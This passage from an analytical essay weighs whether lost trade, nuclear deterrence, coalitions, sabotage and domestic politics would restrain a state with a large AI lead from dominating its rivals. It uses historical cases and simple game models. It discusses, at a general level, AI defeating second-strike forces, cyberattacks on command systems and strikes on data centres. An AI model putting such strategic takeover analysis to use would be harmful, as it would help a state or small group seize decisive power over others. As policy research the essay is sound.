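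Bonfatti and O'Rourke also find that a leader may do best to give up its ability to blockade if a follower is becoming dependent quickly but catching up slowly, because the follower then has less reason to attack. If the follower is catching up fast, the leader will want to keep that ability, as Britain did before 1914. A leader that controls other countries' access to AI might give up the equivalent power by letting them keep their own copies of the AI systems they rely on.

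Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 is a clearer example of a state giving up trade it still had. In 1940 the Soviet Union supplied 74 percent of Germany's imported phosphates, 67 percent of its asbestos and 34 percent of its oil, and deliveries continued until the night of the invasion. Hitler wanted to own these resources so that no enemy could cut them off, and he expected to win within months. A quick victory would have made the trade loss brief, but German troops never reached the main oilfields at Baku.

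### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years after August 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It also produced roughly half the world's manufactured goods. Some people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. A successful attack might have given the United States something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

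Trade could hardly have prevented this, because the United States traded very little with the Soviet Union. The main exceptions were manganese and chromium ores, which American steelmakers needed. When Washington tightened its controls on exports to the Soviet bloc in 1948, Moscow cut its shipments of both. American firms bought more from India and Africa, and Washington kept the controls. It did not retreat as it did over rare earths in 2025, probably because several other countries could supply the ores.

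American leaders held back from attacking the Soviet Union for other reasons. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the bombing alone would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor seriously hinder a Soviet advance to the west. Many officials also found a surprise attack morally repugnant, and President Truman rejected preventive war.

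The expected gain after every cost except trade (N in the inequality) was probably negative. So a state with a dramatic lead over its main rival might not try to dominate it, even if it would lose very little trade by doing so.

American leaders may also have felt little urgency, because many expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought it might last 20 years. The CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested their first in August 1949. A government that knew its lead would end within months might have made a different choice.

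The United States made some use of its atomic monopoly. In 1946 it offered to place atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, the United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, though these particular aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs. It relied on an airlift to supply the city.

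### Russia in 2022

Before it invaded Ukraine, Russia sold most of its exported gas to Europe and had built up about $630 billion in foreign reserves. President Putin seems to have expected a quick victory, and probably expected Europe's dependence on Russian gas to limit its response. After the invasion, Western governments froze roughly half of the reserves. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later said that nobody predicting what sanctions the West would impose had expected the freeze.

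Outside forecasters made the opposite mistake. In April 2022 the IMF expected Russian GDP to shrink by 8.5 percent that year, and the World Bank expected 11.2 percent. Russia's statistical agency later put the fall at a little over 1 percent, and the economy grew in the next two years. High energy prices supported Russia's income, and the country sold much more of its oil to India and China. But GDP includes tanks and shells, which households don't consume, so the fall in GDP understates what Russian households lost.

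An AI leader might avoid much of the expected loss in a similar way. Countries that badly need its AI may keep paying for it after it has coerced another country, as India bought Russian oil. But the freezing of Russia's reserves suggests that a leader could overlook the sanction that turns out to hurt most.

### How trade entered these decisions

Leaders rarely accepted a large, certain loss of trade for something better. British ministers in 1839 expected force to restore trade with China. In 1914, Grey expected Britain to lose its continental trade even if it stayed neutral, and Japan had already lost its American oil when it attacked in 1941. Germany in June 1941 and Russia in 2022 came closest to deliberately sacrificing trade, but both attacked because they expected to win quickly. These leaders could choose war without expecting a gain large enough to make trade trivial, because they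 thought war would add little to the losses they already faced or that the losses would soon end.

We can't tell from these cases how often trade restrains states, because all but the American one are wars. If a government drops a demand early because it fears losing trade, historians may have little to write about. The American retreat on tariffs in 2025 looks minor beside any of these wars, but it may be the best example of trade restraining a stronger state.

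Britain in 1839 most resembles an AI leader that still depends on others. It had a broad technological lead and needed an import it couldn't replace, but used force against China anyway. The American nuclear monopoly is closer to the case of a leader deciding whether to stop a rival from catching up. The United States had a powerful new technology and knew that its lead would end, though not when. The British case makes the claim more believable and the American case makes it less so, largely because the risks differed. China could do Britain little harm, whereas the Soviet Union could have taken western Europe.

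None of these states was growing fast enough to outgrow a trade loss within months. Britain's economy grew by about 2 percent a year around 1840, and even Japan's industry, at its interwar growth rate, would have needed more than a year and a half to make up for losing a tenth of its output. These cases therefore can't test Davidson's suggestion that a state leading in AI might accept a huge loss because it would soon outgrow the loss. But faster growth would probably not have changed the American decision, because American leaders feared a war in Europe much more than losing Soviet trade.

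## What other costs would restrain the leader, and what would its rivals do?

A leader that no longer cared about lost trade might still fear nuclear retaliation, a hostile alliance or its own voters. In the inequality, these costs are part of H, the harm from a failed attempt, and R, the losses that follow whether or not the attempt succeeds. If rivals doubt that such costs will restrain the leader, they have a reason to act first.

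### Nuclear retaliation

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which is why even North Korea is quite secure against invasion (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, 2025). AI could make the leader's economy many times larger without making its cities any safer from nuclear attack.

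The damage from retaliation also grows with the economy, because a missile can destroy more in a richer country. Imports may grow more slowly than output, so H is less likely than T to become trivial.

Putting a dollar value on lives allows a rough comparison between the risk of mass deaths and the loss of trade. American regulators value a life at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, ten million deaths would be a loss of $130 trillion, or about four years of American GDP. A 5 percent chance of this would be an expected loss of $6.5 trillion, compared with expected trade losses of $4.7 trillion over a decade. At a 1 percent chance, the expected loss from deaths falls to $1.3 trillion, and lost trade becomes the larger cost. But most presidents would probably give up far more than these sums to avoid even a small chance of losing several cities.

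Nuclear weapons don't prevent every kind of coercion. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the outcome of a nuclear confrontation depends largely on which side cares more. A state can credibly threaten nuclear war to defend its territory or its government's survival, but hardly to protect a mining concession. China's weapons might therefore protect it from conquest but not from smaller demands. The prospect of losing trade could still be the leader's main reason not to make those smaller demands. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Some, such as Germany and Japan, rely on American protection, which would be of little use against American demands.

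### What AI would have to achieve

A leader could escape nuclear deterrence only by defeating its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to do this: destroy all the rival's weapons at once, shoot down its missiles, or disable the systems that order a launch.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might detect them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. Missile trucks are easier to find, because AI can search satellite images much faster than human analysts. But the rival could jam the sensors, play recorded submarine noise underwater, build decoy trucks and cover its roads with netting.

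The attacker would have to find nearly every submarine, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. If a rival had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each, it would have only a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99 percent each, there would be almost a 10 percent chance that at least one survived. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine in the same way would give the attacker better odds, though one countermeasure might then protect the whole fleet.

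Missile defence systems have less than half an hour to track and hit warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy mentioned American plans to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. This is about half a percent of American GDP a year, so a leader with an economy nine times larger could afford several such systems. But decoys are often much cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. A rival could also use underwater drones or, as Fearon suggests, smuggle small nuclear weapons into the leader's cities as criminals smuggle drugs.

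Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are AI's most plausible route to disabling command systems. But states build backup networks that run on different software, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had Perimeter, a system designed to retaliate automatically if the country's leaders were dead.

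The attacker also couldn't test its plan on the real target, because a rehearsal might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report of where every Chinese weapon is. Fearon doubts that any system could justify such confidence. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't predict the choice. Patell and Guest cite forthcoming work by Coates, who also concludes that a state with sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because too many technical conditions would have to hold.

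### Could AI move faster than the countermeasures?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more worried in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), because they expect superintelligence to speed up all military research at once. They suggest it might locate every mobile launcher, make missile defence work, or produce a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide. Pimpale similarly argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large AI lead could weaken the restraint that nuclear weapons have imposed on great powers since the 1950s.

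The disagreement is largely about speed. Winter-Levy cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. If AI made research ten times faster, 20 years of progress might take two, and the rival could hardly build a quieter fleet in that time. But the leader would also have to build new sensors and place huge numbers of them in the ocean, some in waters its rival patrols. Between the 1960s and 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits, but never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

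The doubters therefore seem right about a leader whose software has improved much faster than its factories. Their case is weaker for a leader that can build millions of sensors and interceptors in a few months, since its rival might have no time to respond.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a lesser advantage, which they call "subnuclear dominance". A state might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy another country's critical infrastructure, but still be vulnerable to nuclear attack. This seems more realistic for a leader that depends on others, and it would make coercion much more effective. But the target might regard the collapse of its power grid as a reason to use nuclear weapons, and neither side would know in advance exactly how much damage would provoke that response.

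### Coalitions and sabotage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a decisive military advantage must hold against every plausible coalition. If the leader had a 90 percent chance of disarming China and, independently, a 90 percent chance of disarming Russia, it would have only an 81 percent chance of disarming both. Attacking China alone would leave Russia with its weapons and a strong reason to prepare for war.

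A coalition could also punish the leader without fighting, for instance by imposing an embargo or pooling chips to build its own AI. R should include these losses if they would follow even a successful attempt. But coalitions are hard to organise, because each member would prefer others to make the sacrifices, and the leader could offer its best AI to countries that stayed out. A series of small demands on separate countries might never unite them, whereas an attempt to disarm a great power probably would.

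Rivals might instead try to stop the leader before it becomes too strong. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, using anything from covert cyberattacks on AI training to strikes on data centres. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did so, which suggests that governments are reluctant to order such attacks even when they have seriously considered them.

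The threat of sabotage restrains the leader only if not exploiting its lead would prevent the sabotage. If rivals would attack its data centres just because its lead was growing, the leader would suffer that harm whether or not it exploited the lead, so the harm would belong in neither H nor R. Britain in 1914 could likewise discount the trade it expected to lose either way. A leader that expects sabotage whatever it does may even decide to strike first.

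*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks. Rivals would then have less reason to attack. But the leader would also have less to fear from exploiting its lead, so its resilience might not reassure rivals.

### Who pays at home?

In the earlier ten-year illustration, a rupture cost the United States an average of $940 billion a year, or about $7,000 per household. Some households would lose more than others. A carworker whose factory had no chips might lose their job, while a software engineer might notice only higher prices.

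Companies that supply AI or weapons could profit from the same policy. Suppose that exploiting the lead brings gains worth 5 percent of national consumption and trade losses worth 3 percent. If these companies and their owners receive 90 percent of the gains and bear 10 percent of the losses, they come out ahead by 4.2 percent of national consumption, while everyone else loses 2.2 percent. The country as a whole gains, but most people have a good reason to oppose the policy, so the prospect of losing trade could still restrain a democratic leader.

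A government can also exploit a lead when the country as a whole would lose by it. If the total gain were only 2 percent and the shares stayed the same, the country would lose, but the companies would still have a net gain of 1.5 percent. A government that listened mainly to them would exploit the lead. It could tax the winners to compensate the losers, but only if the total gain exceeded the total loss, and workers might not trust it to do so.

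Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters would probably care more about their own lost income. Manufacturers could also lobby against a policy that threatened their supplies, if they learned about it in time. A campaign of demands and export bans might take months, but an AI-run attack could be over before Congress debated it. Patell and Guest note that one proposed war powers law covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. A rapid attack by automated systems might meet neither condition.

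AI could weaken domestic opposition in other ways. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over foreign states. If the government also drew most of its revenue from AI companies, it might have little reason to care about losses to other firms and their workers.

### Why rivals might act early

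Powell's model shows how a future leader's indifference to trade could cause a conflict today. Suppose the leader and a rival must divide something worth 100 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war now, which would destroy a fifth of the value. War would also end trade worth 2 a year to the rival, so it can expect 38 a year from fighting now (half of 80, minus 2). The rival expects the leader's chance of winning to rise to 80 percent.

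If the leader still stands to lose trade worth 8 a year, a later war would be worth 56 to it (80 percent of 80, minus 8). It should then accept a peaceful division that gives it 56 and leaves the rival with 44. The rival would get only 38 by fighting now, so it does better to wait. But if AI has made the lost trade trivial, the leader will insist on at least 64, which leaves the rival with no more than 36. The rival then does better to fight now, so it attacks even though the leader hasn't threatened it.

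War becomes more likely, as it does under decoupling, because it would destroy less trade. Instead of starting a war, the rival could stop exporting gallium and rare earths while the leader still needed them, but this would end the trade that was restraining the leader.

Under the same model, full-scale nuclear war seems unlikely. If war would destroy half or more of what the two sides were fighting over, no shift in power would be large enough to satisfy Powell's condition for attacking. Sabotage and limited strikes are more plausible, because the attacker can hope to avoid most of that destruction. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk such an attack if it believed it could remove the leader's advantage without provoking a full nuclear response.

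Experts disagree about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and colleagues, including Mueller, at the low end. In the RAND collection, Mueller stresses that what governments believe can matter more than what the technology can do. Even if Fearon is right that AI won't make a disarming strike possible, a rival that believes it will could still attack.

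### Can the leader reassure its rivals?

In Patell and Guest's model of reassurance, a restrained leader gains nothing from dominating its rival, while an aggressive leader gains a great deal. The rival can't tell which one it faces and must decide whether to attack before the leader gets a decisive advantage.

The leader might try to prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice upfront (a *sunk cost*), perhaps by scrapping some of its weapons. But an aggressive leader can make the same sacrifice. If the leader would lose 10 in a preventive war, a restrained leader would give up as much as 10 to avoid it. An aggressive leader that expected to gain 50 from domination would give up as much as 60, because avoiding the war would also preserve its chance to dominate. An aggressive leader would therefore match any sacrifice that a restrained one was willing to make, and rivals could not tell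 them apart.

*Tying hands* means creating a penalty that the leader suffers only if it breaks its promise. This can work, but in the example the penalty would have to be at least 50. Damage to the leader's reputation probably wouldn't be enough, since a state with a decisive advantage might not need other countries' goodwill much.

A deposit with a third party has the problem of scale described earlier. The leader could also wait until it got the assets back, or use its new power to seize them. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a country the leader doesn't control. The leader could use the chips remotely as long as it behaved, and the host could destroy them if it didn't.

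Trade works in a similar way, because partners can withdraw it if the leader breaks its promise, and unlike a fixed deposit it may grow with the economy. But the threat of losing trade restrains the leader only if the loss would exceed the gain from breaking the promise. A trade loss of 3 percent of consumption would make a promise believable if even an aggressive leader would gain only 2 percent by breaking it, but it would do little to stop a leader that expected to gain 50 percent. The loss might be large enough if the leader's imports were very hard to replace, but a state with a decisive advantage could probably seize the supplies.

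Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs enough when a state's survival is at stake. They examine the assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, so their argument doesn't apply to ordinary leads. They think states should agree not to build it and check that others comply. Checking doesn't change what a state would gain by cheating, but it lets each side see whether the other has kept its word.

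They illustrate this with a game in which two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will too, so the checks could be far from perfect. But the result depends on the assumption that the risk of war or of losing control of the AI makes winning the race worth much less than mutual restraint. For a government that valued winning at 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did.

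Katzke and Futerman believe that a superintelligence project would be easy to detect, since it would need enormous data centres. Patell and Guest are less optimistic about verification, partly because they consider a leader that already has powerful AI. The leader's rivals would have to confirm that none of its systems could help it dominate them and that it was not hiding others.

### Why partial reassurance may be enough

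In response to these difficulties, Patell and Guest argue that rivals are unlikely to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will achieve it and that it would abuse it. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint would have to last only until then.

In their model, a rival attacks only if the chance that the leader will dominate it exceeds the cost of a preventive war divided by the cost of being dominated. If those costs are 10 and 100, the rival will tolerate a chance of up to 10 percent.

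Suppose the rival sees a 30 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would obtain it if so, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then abuse it. The combined chance is 12 percent, so the rival attacks. If the United States can lower the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse from 80 to 60 percent, the combined chance falls to 9 percent and the rival holds back. But if the rival were certain that the United States would obtain a decisive advantage, the same reassurance would not be enough, because the estimate would have to fall from 80 to 10 percent.

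Trade could provide some of that reassurance. A mildly aggressive American government might like to dominate its rival, but not if it meant losing 3 percent of consumption. If the rival thought a quarter of the governments it feared were like this, the prospect of lost trade alone would reduce the chance of abuse from 80 to 60 percent, just enough to prevent an attack in this example.

This makes trade useful while the lead is modest or its consequences are uncertain, even if trade would fail against a leader that everyone knew was about to gain a decisive advantage. But trade might only barely be enough. If the rival thought domination would be 20 times as bad as a preventive war, it would tolerate only a 5 percent chance of domination, and trade would no longer reassure it enough. Uncertainty can also frighten a rival. Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the main danger is a long period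 in which states can't judge one another's progress, because that invites miscalculation. A leader that wanted trade to reassure its rivals would therefore have to let them see both how far its AI had advanced and how much it still needed to buy from them.
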